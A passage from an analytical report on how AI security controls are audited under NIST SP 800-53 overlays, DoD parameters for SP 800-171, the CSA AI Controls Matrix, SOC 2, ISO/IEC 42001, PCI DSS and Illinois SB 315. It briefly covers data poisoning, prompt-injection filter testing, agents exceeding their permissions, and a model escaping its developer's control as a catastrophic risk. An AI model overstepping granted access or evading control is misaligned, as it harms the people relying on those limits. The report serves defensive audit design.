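|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | Minimum access for people, services, models and pipelines |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | Yes | Models, data pipelines and machine-learning libraries as part of the recorded configuration |
| CM-04, Impact Analyses | Yes | How a small change could alter the model's behaviour |
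| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scanning of machine-learning frameworks, libraries and model files |
| SA-11(02), Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | No | Weaknesses in the model, its data sets and the tools used to build it |
| SA-15(01), Quality Metrics | No | Measures of reliable training data and resistance to known attacks |
| SA-15(08), Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | No | Lessons from earlier deployments |
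| SC-05(03), Denial-of-Service Detection and Monitoring | No | Unusual activity, including overload caused by uncontrolled retraining |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Leaks of training data or details of the model |
| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | System commands hidden in input data |
| SI-04(02), Automated Tools for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Automatic detection of attempts to poison or deceive the model |

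Selecting a control also affects the audit, even when NIST doesn't change its wording. Six of the 11 controls are enhancements from outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that adopts the overlay may take on six new duties. Those duties have their own parameters to set. SC-07(10), for instance, requires exfiltration tests but doesn't specify how often. NIST's outline doesn't set a frequency either, and says only that it may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

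### Does the discussion text bind an auditor?

Discussion text doesn't bind an auditor on its own. SP 800-53 offers it as information that organisations can use as needed, and the determination statements in SP 800-53A are based on the requirement. The outline adds none for AI. An auditor can use the discussion to interpret an unclear word in a requirement, but has no determination statement to justify failing a company that ignores the rest. An agency could make the discussion binding by writing it into a contract.

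NIST's choice of verbs fits this reading. Under AC-06, for example, organisations "consider" giving separate identities to different parts of an AI system. A company that briefly considered the idea and rejected it would still have done what the control describes.

The discussion sometimes goes well beyond the requirement. SI-03(08) requires detecting unauthorised operating-system commands. In the new discussion text, NIST also wants the software that takes in data to look for commands hidden in the input, much as websites check for text that would manipulate a database. This is a good idea for a résumé screener that opens files from strangers. But a company could monitor its operating system, skip the check on incoming files and still satisfy the requirement as written.

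US Defense Department officials treated the difference between requirement and discussion as important when they commented on a draft of SP 800-171. Mason (2023), in *Comment Template for Initial Public Draft of NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*, asked NIST to restore the old, shorter requirement on least privilege and put the explanation in the discussion. But Mason also asked NIST to delete a sentence from the discussion of logging failures because it suggested that an organisation might do nothing after alerting its staff. A company might read that sentence as permission to do nothing more, even though discussion text can't create a duty.

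### Least privilege in two systems

AC-06 shows how much an auditor would gain from the new text if it were binding. The catalogue requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. In its discussion, NIST extends this to models and to pipelines, which are the automated steps that prepare data and train a model. NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines, the services that run the finished model and the programs that monitor it. It also suggests limiting each service account to specific data sets, model files and computing resources.

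The first of two predictive AI examples in NIST's outline is a model that reads sensor data from machines, predicts failures and creates work orders for repairs. Its owner later updates the model with records of the maintenance the machines actually needed. An auditor could ask, "Can the account that runs this model do anything except read sensor data and create work orders?" The auditor would examine the account's permissions and interview a maintenance planner about what the model has to do. The auditor could then use the account to try to change old sensor readings in a test copy of the system. The attempt should fail, because otherwise an attacker who took over the account could poison the data for the next update.

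The second example is a résumé screener that predicts which candidates will succeed and that the employer updates after interviews and hires. The auditor could ask, "Does the program that scores résumés use the same account as the one that retrains the model?" Only retraining requires records of past hiring decisions. If the programs share an account, a malicious file that exploits a flaw in the scoring program could give an attacker access to those records. The auditor can answer the question from a list of accounts, perhaps in a few minutes. If another company hosts the model, though, the training account may belong to that company, and the employer would need evidence from it.

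A company with one shared account could argue that it meets the catalogue's requirement, because the account has only the permissions that its two tasks need. NIST could rule out that argument by turning part of the discussion into a requirement, for example:

*Each training pipeline, model service and monitoring program has its own account, which can reach only the data sets and model files on an approved list.*

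This wording fits both examples without prescribing a product, and two auditors would now agree about the shared account. It needs a scope rule for hosted models. The company still decides what goes on the approved list, and ETSI's provision on permissions has the same weakness.

### The scan interval in RA-05

RA-05 is the only sample control in which NIST fills in a parameter. The value requires a scan when the organisation deploys the system, another after any significant change to the model or pipeline, and further scans at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The first two requirements are tied to events, so an auditor can take the dates of deployments and changes from the organisation's records and check whether a scan followed each one.

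The last part of the old blank contains a new one. Suppose a factory deploys its maintenance model in January, makes no significant changes and chooses an interval of two years. It needs only one scan before the end of the second year, unless someone reports a new vulnerability that could affect the system, in which case the catalogue separately requires a scan. Another factory with the same model could choose an interval of one month and scan about 24 times over the same period. Both would conform if each based its interval on a risk assessment.

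"Significant" is also open to interpretation. A company that retrains its model on the latest month of data might not count this as significant, even though the new data could alter the model's behaviour. NIST could define any newly trained model as a significant change and cap the interval at, say, three months. But for a model that retrains every night, this would mean 365 scans a year, most of them checking libraries that hadn't changed since the day before. A better trigger for this kind of scan might be a change to the software around the model, with a separate test of the model's behaviour after retraining.

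### Who should fill in the blanks?

The Defense Department has had to decide this for SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The second revision had 110 requirements, none with parameters. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), the third revision, replaced it and has 97 requirements, some with parameters left blank. *Final update to NIST CUI publications features ‘organization-defined parameters’* (Friedman, 2024) reported that NIST used parameters to give flexibility to agencies with different missions and risks.

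Mason objected that a contractor with 1,000 contracts might have to meet 1,000 different versions of the requirements, often on the same network. Meeting the strictest version of each requirement wouldn't necessarily help, because an agency could insist on its exact value and so put the network in breach of another contract. Mason wanted NIST to write standard values into the requirements, such as a 30-minute lockout after three failed logins in ten minutes and at least 12 months of log retention. Mason also pointed out that the government can't set some of the values, such as which people or roles inside a private company should receive an alert.

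NIST decided to use fewer parameters after these and other complaints, according to *NIST plans to reduce number of tailoring parameters* (Friedman, 2023). The department was still not satisfied. In *Comment Template for Final Public Draft NIST SP 800-171, Revision 3*, Guissanie (2024) argued that only a few blanks, such as the frequency of a review, are simple enough for an agency to fill in. The rest require knowledge of how a system operates, which the agency doesn't have. Guissanie added that contracting officers couldn't fill in the blanks separately for some 100,000 contracts a year, and preferred to let contractors choose the values, with NIST providing an acceptable range in case they chose badly.

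In April 2025 the department nevertheless set its own values for all its contractors (Nagel and Desai, 2025, *DoD Publishes Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST SP 800-171 Rev. 3*). Many are exact. CompliancePoint's *Organization-Defined Parameters for NIST 800-171 r3* lists scans at least monthly, and deadlines of 30, 90 and 180 days for fixing high-, moderate- and low-risk vulnerabilities. Passwords need at least 16 characters, four more than Mason had proposed. An auditor can now check whether a contractor met the department's deadline, as well as whether it set one. A contractor that takes 45 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability fails the requirement, even if its own policy allows that long.

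The department also used a parameter to restore a rule that NIST had dropped. The second revision required encryption software that had passed the government's validation process. Guissanie complained that the draft of the third revision left the type of encryption open. The department set the parameter to require validated software again. A central authority can make a requirement stricter for its own contractors this way without waiting for NIST to rewrite it.

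Centrally set values work less well where the right value depends on the system. NIST's requirement for configuration settings calls for the most restrictive mode "consistent with operational requirements" and leaves the settings blank. The department filled the blank mainly by telling contractors to use published security configurations as appropriate and to record any deviations. Contractors still have to judge which configurations are appropriate and what their operations require. This supports Guissanie's distinction between simple frequencies and values that need local knowledge.

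A centrally set value can also be wrong for some systems. The department's list of events to log makes sense for office computers. It includes printing a document and starting Firefox or Microsoft Office, but not a model's inputs and outputs. A contractor could log every event on the list and still be unable to reconstruct why its résumé screener rejected someone. Letting the contractor choose which events to log might produce a better log, provided it knew what to record.

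Even when one authority sets the values, they can conflict with another's. In McCarter's *Flexibility in Finalized NIST SP 800-171 Revision 3 Security Policy* (2024), lawyer Alex Major called parameters potentially both a "gift and curse" for contractors because agencies may set different values. If two agencies each set a minimum scanning frequency, a contractor can meet both requirements by following the stricter one, but it can't meet both if the agencies prescribe incompatible settings.

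No audit evidence yet shows that the department's values make verdicts more consistent. Defence contractors show compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), by self-assessment or independent assessment before they win a contract, according to training slides from DARPA (2026), the department's research agency. The certification's second level still uses the second revision of SP 800-171, according to *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained* by the security firm Petronella Technology Group, so the new values don't yet apply there. The third level already combines a different set of NIST requirements with department-approved parameters, according to DoD's *CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments*.

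For AI, the department's experience suggests that NIST should set some parameters itself and leave others to each company. NIST could set minimum scan frequencies and repair deadlines in each overlay, since choosing them requires little knowledge of a particular company. It could give a range for the time between exfiltration tests, perhaps one to six months depending on the data, which would let an auditor reject a two-year interval. A company would still decide which data sets its scoring service may read or what level of unusual activity should trigger an alert, and it should record its reasons before the audit period begins.

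The overlays also need to name who fills in each blank. Mason complained that "organization" in the draft of SP 800-171 sometimes meant the government and sometimes the contractor. With AI, it could also mean the company that supplies the model. If a bank rents a model and the bank's overlay calls for scans at "organization-defined intervals", the bank and the supplier could each assume that the other had chosen the interval.

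## Audit steps for each role in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit, tries to prevent this kind of misunderstanding with its AI Controls Matrix, which gives auditors separate steps for each type of company in the supply chain. It published the matrix in July 2025 and version 1.1 in June 2026. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), there are 247 control objectives in 18 domains, plus 320 questions in a self-assessment questionnaire.

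The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles. A model provider trains and distributes models, an application provider builds products on them, and an AI customer uses those products. A cloud provider supplies the infrastructure, and an "orchestrated service provider" runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems. Each control has the same wording for every role, and only the guidance on implementing and auditing it differs, whereas ETSI names the role in the provision itself.

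The Alliance calls all 247 sentences control objectives, though some are closer to requirements. MDS-08 requires cryptographic hashes and a check at least once a year, whereas AIS-11 reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." An auditor therefore has to get almost everything they need to know about AIS-11 from the audit steps.

The implementation guides contain less role-specific guidance. In the first five controls of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), only two points are specific to application providers. The rest is advice for all providers, and most of it appears twice.

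### One control in three audits

Control MDS-02 requires companies to scan model artefacts (the files that make up a model) for vulnerabilities and attacks, both at each stage of the service's life and whenever a model changes hands. One danger, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, is that some common file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run any code hidden in them when a computer loads the file. An attacker who plants code in a popular free model could take over the machines of everyone who downloads it.

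The Cloud Security Alliance lists nine audit steps for this control in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and six in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). For application providers, the steps depend on what the company does with the model.

| Audited company | What the auditor examines | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Scanner settings and reports, repairs, and the procedure for handing over the model | The model provider |
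| Application provider that uses a model unchanged | The model's source, its signature or checksum if there is one, and any scan before deployment | The application provider and its supplier |
| Application provider that fine-tunes a model | Scanner settings and reports for every stage it handles, repairs, and the hand-over procedure | The application provider |
| AI customer | Contracts, suppliers' certificates and audit reports, questionnaires if needed, and a plan for reviewing suppliers | Mostly its suppliers and their auditors |

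The split for application providers determines which assessment steps apply. A bank that uses a model unchanged has to follow seven steps, at least once a year or when it adopts a new model. If it fine-tunes the model, it has to follow ten steps that are more demanding, and if it trains its own, it has to follow the model provider's steps. The Alliance could therefore increase the bank's duties with its influence over the model without writing three separate controls.

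The customer's answers depend almost entirely on what the supplier or its auditor says. For a related control on training security, the Alliance tells customers to demand certificates, audits or third-party assessments instead of accepting a supplier's own assurances. It doesn't repeat this for scanning, so a customer might pass with only a completed questionnaire on file.

An application provider can also depend on its supplier more than the list of steps suggests. A valid signature or matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe. The auditor must check for "any" scan by the application provider, but it is unclear whether the provider fails if it did none. A company that reaches the model over the internet never receives a file to scan. If the model provider's scanner misses the malicious code and nobody else scans the file, all three companies could pass their audits.

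### How precise the steps are

The model provider's guide has 83 numbered steps for the 13 controls in the model security domain. Only two steps state an interval, a year in both cases, and none sets a numerical pass mark. The auditor has to judge whether the scanning frequency fits the company's risk appetite and best practice. As with NIST's risk-based intervals, a company could scan rarely and still pass.

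AIS-11, the control on agents, has 16 audit steps across the same three roles. The table sorts the steps by the most concrete thing each one gives the auditor to look at.

| What the auditor gets | Model provider | Application provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific record to inspect | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A safeguard to examine, with no record or test specified | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A policy, process or training programme to confirm | 1 | 1 | 4 |

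One or two placements are debatable. For example, the customer must base its approvals of agent tools on documented risk assessments, but the auditor's task is to review the approval process. None of the 16 steps includes an interval or a threshold.

The application provider's steps are the most useful of these. The Alliance tells the auditor to request a list of agents, with the interfaces each can call and the actions each may take, and to check the logs for unauthorised actions. The auditor can compare the list with the logs to find any agent that went beyond its permissions. The auditor must also verify that technical barriers keep agents within their limits, but the Alliance doesn't suggest trying to cross one. One auditor might therefore only read the settings, while another tells the agent to open a forbidden file. Only the second would notice a barrier that is configured but doesn't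 work.

Even the more exact controls can leave the auditor checking a procedure instead of its results. Under MDS-08, a model provider must compare its saved models with their recorded hashes at least annually. The audit step is to review the procedures for this comparison, so a company might pass in a year when nobody ran the check. Even if the company runs it every January, it might not discover that someone altered a model in February until the following January.

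Some steps in other domains are much better. For secure development, the Alliance tells auditors to obtain a list of all models that the provider developed or changed during the audit period, and to compare it with training logs and deployment records, which can reveal a model that the provider left off. Auditors then inspect the test reports and other records for a "representative sample" of those models. However, the Alliance doesn't give a sample size, so one auditor might inspect 3 models and another 30.

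The audited company's policy can also limit the evidence an auditor sees. LOG-08 concerns measures that let customers remove sensitive data from logs. One step is to examine real logs for data that shouldn't be there, but if company policy forbids this, the auditor may cite the policy and skip the step. The Alliance suggests checking logs from a test environment instead, but these might contain only invented names and addresses, and so show little about what happens to real ones.

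### Where the tailoring breaks down

Separate steps for five roles are a lot of text to keep consistent, and the guides contain several mistakes. In the customer's guide, the steps for 8 of the 13 model security controls are nearly identical to the application provider's. Suppose a law firm uses a chatbot through a web browser. An auditor following these steps would have to verify that the firm checks the model's integrity before deployment, although the firm doesn't have the model file and plays no part in deploying it.

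The application provider's steps for MDS-03, on model documentation, duplicate those for MDS-09, on digital signatures. An auditor who follows them literally will check signatures and never read the documentation. In the model provider's guide, the steps for secure file formats are described as focusing on the orchestrated service provider's duties. A competent auditor would notice these errors and improvise, but different auditors might choose different checks.

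### What a buyer learns from STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the Alliance's two-level assurance programme, which uses the matrix. At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire about its own service and the Alliance lists it in a public registry. Nobody outside the company audits the answers, so a buyer learns only what the supplier claims. The claims are still useful, because a bank choosing between two chatbot suppliers can compare their answers to the same questions, ask for the evidence behind the important ones, and write those answers into the contract.

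A Level 1 company can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted if its answers pass an automated check. The Alliance's programme page doesn't explain how the software scores an answer or what the pass mark is. Software that sees only the questionnaire could find missing, vague or contradictory answers, but it couldn't check whether a supplier that claims to scan every model does. A buyer can therefore learn something from the badge about the quality of the answers, but little about whether they are true.

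Level 2 adds an independent assessment. A company can build on an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security management, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The Alliance also appears to require a questionnaire that has passed the automated check. A buyer can conclude that an outsider examined controls from the matrix, which is far better evidence than a questionnaire. The buyer would need details of the assessment's scope to learn which controls, systems and roles it covered. For example, the provider of a support chatbot might have passed as an application provider, and the buyer would learn little from its certificate about how another company trained the model.

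Level 2 results may also be based on different tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines*, a 2025 draft for peer review, calls its steps "not exhaustive or prescriptive by nature". The Alliance's 2026 guide for model providers tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures as technology and regulation change. This flexibility keeps audits current but makes their results harder to compare.

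### The cost of 247 controls

Bregkou says the Alliance updated the matrix in 2026 because threats such as data poisoning persist, companies are adopting agents quickly, and new laws are coming into force. The Alliance also wanted the matrix to match the latest version of its Cloud Controls Matrix, so that a company can manage cloud and AI security together. It drew on feedback about the first version and added a comparison with AIUC-1, an agent certification scheme, for companies that deploy agents. Most of these reasons concern wider coverage and easier reuse of existing work, and Bregkou doesn't mention making auditors' verdicts more consistent.

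The update was small, with a net increase of four controls. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* judged the assessment, audit and mapping material more important than the added controls. The article also listed the model security domain as new, but Bregkou says the domain was already in the first version.

Much of the matrix is ordinary security. It contains the whole Cloud Controls Matrix, which supplies 17 of the 18 domains, although the Alliance has added AI controls to some of them. In Bregkou's comparison, 104 of the matrix's 247 controls have no counterpart in AIUC-1. Of those, 97 cover matters such as physical security, staff and business continuity, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. By this rough count, a company would need at least 39% of the controls even if it used no AI.

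A company that already holds a cloud security certificate can reuse much of its evidence for these controls. A company starting from nothing has a lot of work to do. If an auditor needed an hour per control, a full audit would take one person about six weeks. A company can reduce the work by leaving out controls that don't apply to its role or systems, but a buyer then has to check which ones it left out.

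Because the matrix is so broad, a high overall score can also hide important weaknesses. A supplier could satisfy 234 of the 247 controls, or 95%, and fail all 13 in model security. A buyer worried about a poisoned model should therefore look at the model security answers and ignore any overall score.

### Gaps between the companies

Dividing one control among several companies works only if their duties together cover the whole control. Suppose a law firm buys an email agent from a software company, which rents the model from a model provider. Under AIS-11, the model provider's auditor looks at the model's guardrails and its documented limits. The software company's auditor looks at which interfaces the agent can call. The law firm's auditor looks for a policy on agents, staff training, an approval process, monitoring, and a rule that suppliers must document their agents.

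The law firm's administrator decides which mailboxes to connect, and could give the agent access to every partner's correspondence when it needs only one shared inbox. None of the 16 steps requires an auditor to check that setting. An auditor might still find the problem under AIS-02, which includes a step on whether the customer's access policies enforce least privilege. But that step doesn't mention agents, and an auditor might check only the accounts of human staff.

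The matrix also has controls to expose such gaps. The Alliance requires each model provider to record which controls it handles itself, which it inherits from a supplier and which it leaves to its customers. The auditor has to check this record for unclear responsibilities. The provider must also have a process for regularly reviewing its own record and those of its key suppliers. Service agreements must set out the security requirements the parties have agreed on, including who is responsible for what.

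This should catch a control that nobody has claimed, but it is less likely to catch one that two companies have each claimed in part, because the record assigns whole controls. In the email example, the software company could list AIS-11 as its own and the law firm could list it as inherited, and neither would be responsible for the choice of mailboxes. A record with a separate line for each permission the customer grants would show the gap, and the law firm's auditor could compare those lines with the actual settings.

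## Controls chosen by the audited organisation in SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and PCI DSS

The Cloud Security Alliance writes the controls in its own scheme, but SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and PCI DSS give the audited company more say. In SOC 2, management writes the controls. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a company chooses controls after a risk assessment and explains why it left out any on the standard's list. PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, prescribes controls, but a company can replace most of them with its own if it shows that these protect at least as well. Similarly, audits of frontier AI developers in Illinois will soon check, among other things, whether the developers follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves.

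### Controls written by management in SOC 2

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives the customers of a service, such as a cloud platform, an opinion on the controls over their data. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. As Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) explains, a report can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, so a buyer comparing two reports should first check that they cover the same subjects.

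The AICPA sets general criteria and lets the company choose its controls. Criterion CC6.1, for instance, requires the access security over protected information that the company needs to meet its objectives. Those objectives come largely from its promises to customers. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" that a company would normally consider, though it doesn't have to address every one. Management then writes controls that it believes satisfy the criteria. The auditor judges their design and, for a Type 2 report, tests their operation.

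Suppose two companies sell agents that answer email, and their controls differ only in how they limit access. The first company writes, "Staff sign in with a second factor, and managers review staff accounts every quarter." The second company includes the same control and adds, "Each agent can open only the mailboxes its customer has approved, and engineers try to open a forbidden one every month." Over a year, both auditors inspect four account reviews, and the second company's auditor also inspects twelve access tests. If everything passes, both companies can receive a clean opinion, although nobody examined what the first company's agents can open. A careful auditor might reject the first company's design because agents also read protected information, but another might accept it because the criterion doesn't single out agents.

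Two auditors examining the second company would probably reach the same result, because its control is exact. SOC 2 can therefore give reproducible results for one company that cannot be compared with another company's. ISO and IEC ask drafters for results that are both reproducible and comparable.

### Why identical reports are a warning sign

AI companies can thus hold clean SOC 2 reports even though their auditors tested different controls. The AICPA regards this as proper, and worries instead about examinations that are too similar. Accounting firms review one another's work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for these reviews. If a firm produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because it didn't respond to each client's risks, its examinations don't meet professional standards, and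 reviewers call them "nonconforming".

Software vendors have made this problem more common, according to accountants quoted in the February article. Dozens of vendors now sell tools that collect evidence from a client's systems, so an auditor no longer has to gather screenshots and spreadsheets by hand. But some vendors promise a report within weeks or even hours and refer clients to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said one could compare any five reports from such a source and find only the client's logo changed. The vendors reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible.

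The dispute sharpened in March 2026, when an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a compliance software company, of fabricating much of the process. DeepDelver's *Delve* described customers clicking "save" on forms that someone had already filled in. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations included audit conclusions written before the observation period had ended, and controls marked effective without evidence of access reviews or logging. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, repeats a claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used the same template.

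Delve denied the allegations. It said that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Two small start-ups that rent the same cloud service may well need the same password policy, and a vendor can reasonably offer both the same draft. But test results can't be drafted in advance, because the auditor can't know before the test whether four accounts stayed open in August. If the allegations are true, the customers could have chosen suitable controls but didn't, and the auditors didn't notice or didn't object.

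The AICPA's response is based on the idea that reports should differ. If a peer reviewer sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may compare several SOC 2 examinations, often about five, with one another and with earlier years. AICPA staff planned to start contacting reviewers early in the process from 1 June 2026. A firm that fails may have to revise its quality management or pay for outside reviews of its work. This safeguard is useful, but it can only find copied work, so it would miss an auditor who wrote five different reports and accepted weak controls in each.

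A buyer has to read the full report, because the auditor's opinion gives too little detail. A Type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA working group on SOC 2, suggests checking whether the controls reflect the industry's risks and whether the tests suit the controls. A rushed auditor may rely on inquiry, which means accepting the client's word. The buyer of an email agent could search the report for controls on the agent's permissions and see whether the auditor inspected the settings or only interviewed an engineer. Few people other than buyers can make these checks, because the AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the service.

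### Reasons for leaving controls out of ISO/IEC 42001

A SOC 2 report contains the controls that management wrote, so a reader may not notice that a control is missing. ISO/IEC 42001 makes gaps easier to see by giving every company the same reference list, which has 38 controls in nine groups (Colby, 2026, *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*). The standard applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and it covers ethics and reliability as well as security.

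The company first decides which of its AI activities the certificate will cover and assesses their risks. It then chooses controls from the list or elsewhere to treat those risks, and checks its choice against the list for anything it has overlooked. In a document called the statement of applicability, it records which controls it uses and why it has left out the others. The certification auditor checks those reasons against the risk assessment, then looks for evidence that the chosen controls are in place.

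For example, a company that sells a résumé screener might leave out the controls on training data because it rents its model from a supplier. The auditor can ask the engineers whether they train the model. If they fine-tune it each quarter on past hiring decisions, the reason doesn't hold and the company needs those controls. The auditor would find it harder to reject a reason such as "the risk is low", because that depends on the company's own assessment and on how much risk it tolerates.

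A buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still doesn't know which controls the company left out or how demanding the included ones are. The buyer can find the omissions in the statement of applicability, if the company agrees to share it. Colby calls the standard relatively high-level and focused on the organisation, so two companies could both include all 38 controls and still protect their chatbots very differently. A buyer can compare their lists of controls fairly quickly, but needs the technical evidence to compare their security.

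### The customised approach in PCI DSS

The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2024) sets rules for companies that handle payment cards. Its requirements are much more exact than ISO/IEC's and come with testing procedures. A company can follow a requirement as written (the "defined approach") or, since version 4.0, meet the requirement's stated objective by other means (the "customised approach"). According to Goodspeed's *PCI DSS v4.0* (2022), the Council added the second option because companies wanted to use new technologies that didn't fit the old tests.

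The company starts with the Council's objective for the requirement. It designs a control and uses a form called a controls matrix to describe the control and how it meets the objective. It must then show, in a targeted risk analysis, that the control protects at least as well as the defined requirement. The company tests the control, records the results and describes how it will keep the control working. Senior management must approve the documents, and the company must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months, according to the text of the standard reproduced on WithPCI, an unofficial site.

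The assessor, as PCI auditors are called, receives all of this and checks that it is complete. Every customised control is different, so there are no ready-made tests. The assessor devises and carries out the tests, decides whether the control meets the objective, and describes the tests and results in the report. Goodspeed adds that an assessor who helped design or implement a control may not test it.

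The Council distinguishes the customised approach from an older option, compensating controls. A company uses a compensating control when a technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement, such as an old machine that can't run the necessary software. It uses the customised approach when it could meet the requirement but prefers another method. Some requirements don't allow the customised approach. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* gives the example of a ban on storing certain sensitive card data after a payment is authorised. Companies that assess themselves can't use the customised approach, according to Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*.

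### One password rule by both routes

Under Requirement 8.3.6, as WithPCI reproduces it, passwords must have at least 12 characters, or 8 if the system can't handle 12, and contain both letters and digits. The objective is that an attacker can't confirm a guessed password by brute force (trying one password after another), either online at the login page or offline on a stolen copy of the password database.

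Under the defined approach, the assessor reads the password settings and may try to set an 11-character password. This takes minutes, and the only likely disagreement is over whether an old system can support 12 characters.

Suppose a company wants to issue random passwords of eight lowercase letters, which staff on a noisy shop floor can type quickly. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such passwords. If the company stores ordinary hashes of them, a thief with a machine that tests 10 billion guesses per second could try them all in 21 seconds. A random password of 12 lowercase letters and digits would take the same machine up to 15 years.

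The company proposes to make up the difference with a hardware device that holds a secret key and mixes it into each password before the company stores the hash. A thief who has only the database then can't test any guesses. The login page also locks an account after ten wrong attempts. This could well be safer than a longer password, but the assessor has to find out whether anyone can copy the key from the device, whether every login page enforces the lock, and whether an intruder on the network could send guesses straight to the device. Old backups might also hold hashes from before the company installed the device, so whether the company passes could depend on whether the assessor thinks to check them.

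| | Defined approach | Customised approach |
|---|---|---|
| What the company prepares | Its password settings | A controls matrix, a risk analysis, test results, a monitoring plan and management's approval |
| What the assessor does | Compares the settings with the rule | Devises tests of the device, the login pages and the backups, carries them out and writes them up |
| Main judgement | Whether an old system qualifies for the 8-character limit | Whether the device protects at least as well as 12 characters |
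| Repeated every year | The check of the settings | The risk analysis and the tests |

Assessors need the comparison with the defined requirement because the objective is too absolute to be a pass mark. A thief with 1,000 of those machines could try every 12-character password in the example in less than six days, so the Council's own rule might fail the objective if it were read literally. "At least as well as 12 characters" gives the assessor a level to measure against, although comparing a device with a password length still takes expertise.

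Assessors expected disagreements from the start. GuidePoint Security's *PCI DSS 4.0* warned of significant extra work for both sides and "unavoidable differences of opinion" over whether a control meets its objective. Verizon's *Enhanced validation methods and procedures* predicted that some companies' own controls would have unintended consequences. In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published more guidance, including completed examples of the forms. Its *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* said that both options were often misunderstood and that the customised approach suits companies with dedicated risk management staff. A small company will usually do better to buy a system that accepts 12-character passwords.

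### Is the freedom worth its cost?

For AI, the main benefit of letting a company choose its own controls is that they can fit the system. A company can also adopt a new defence as soon as it works, without waiting for a standards body to approve it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts alternative measures for similar reasons.

The company also has an incentive to choose what it already does. This isn't always bad, since staff are more likely to keep up a familiar routine than one invented for the audit. But a company that has reviewed staff accounts for years and never limited what its agents can do can pass with less work by writing a control only for the account reviews. In SOC 2, the auditor is the main defence against this. ISO/IEC 42001 adds a list of controls that makes the omission visible, but the company may still justify it with a generous risk assessment.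 PCI DSS is the strictest, because the company has to use the defined control until it has shown that its own is as good.

The PCI method would work well for the ordinary parts of AI security. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, because no reliable defence exists to serve as the benchmark. A drafter could use a test result as the benchmark instead, but detecting small differences takes many attempts. Suppose the standard's filter lets through 2% of attacks and a company's own filter lets through 3%. An assessor would need nearly 4,000 independent attempts on each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 100 attempts on each, the weaker filter could easily get the better result.

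Drafters can make reports easier to compare by requiring every company to answer the same questions, while still letting each company choose its own controls. For instance, a scheme could require every company with an agent to disclose which accounts the agent can use, who approves changes, and how the auditor tested the limits. A buyer would then at least find the controls in the same place in each report.

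### What auditors must check in Illinois

Illinois has partly taken this course for frontier AI with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty applies to developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

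The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to examine compliance with Section 10, which combines a fixed list of duties with a framework that the developer writes. The framework sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risks. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, where this kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

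| Duty in Section 10 | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a framework | Ten topics, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased model weights | The thresholds, the protections and how strict they are |
| Implement and follow the framework | That the developer must do so | What it has promised to do |
| Keep the framework up to date | A review every year, and publication of material changes with reasons within 30 days | Whether to change it, and how |
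| Publish a report with each new model | Seven basic facts, and summaries of risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators | How it assesses the risks |
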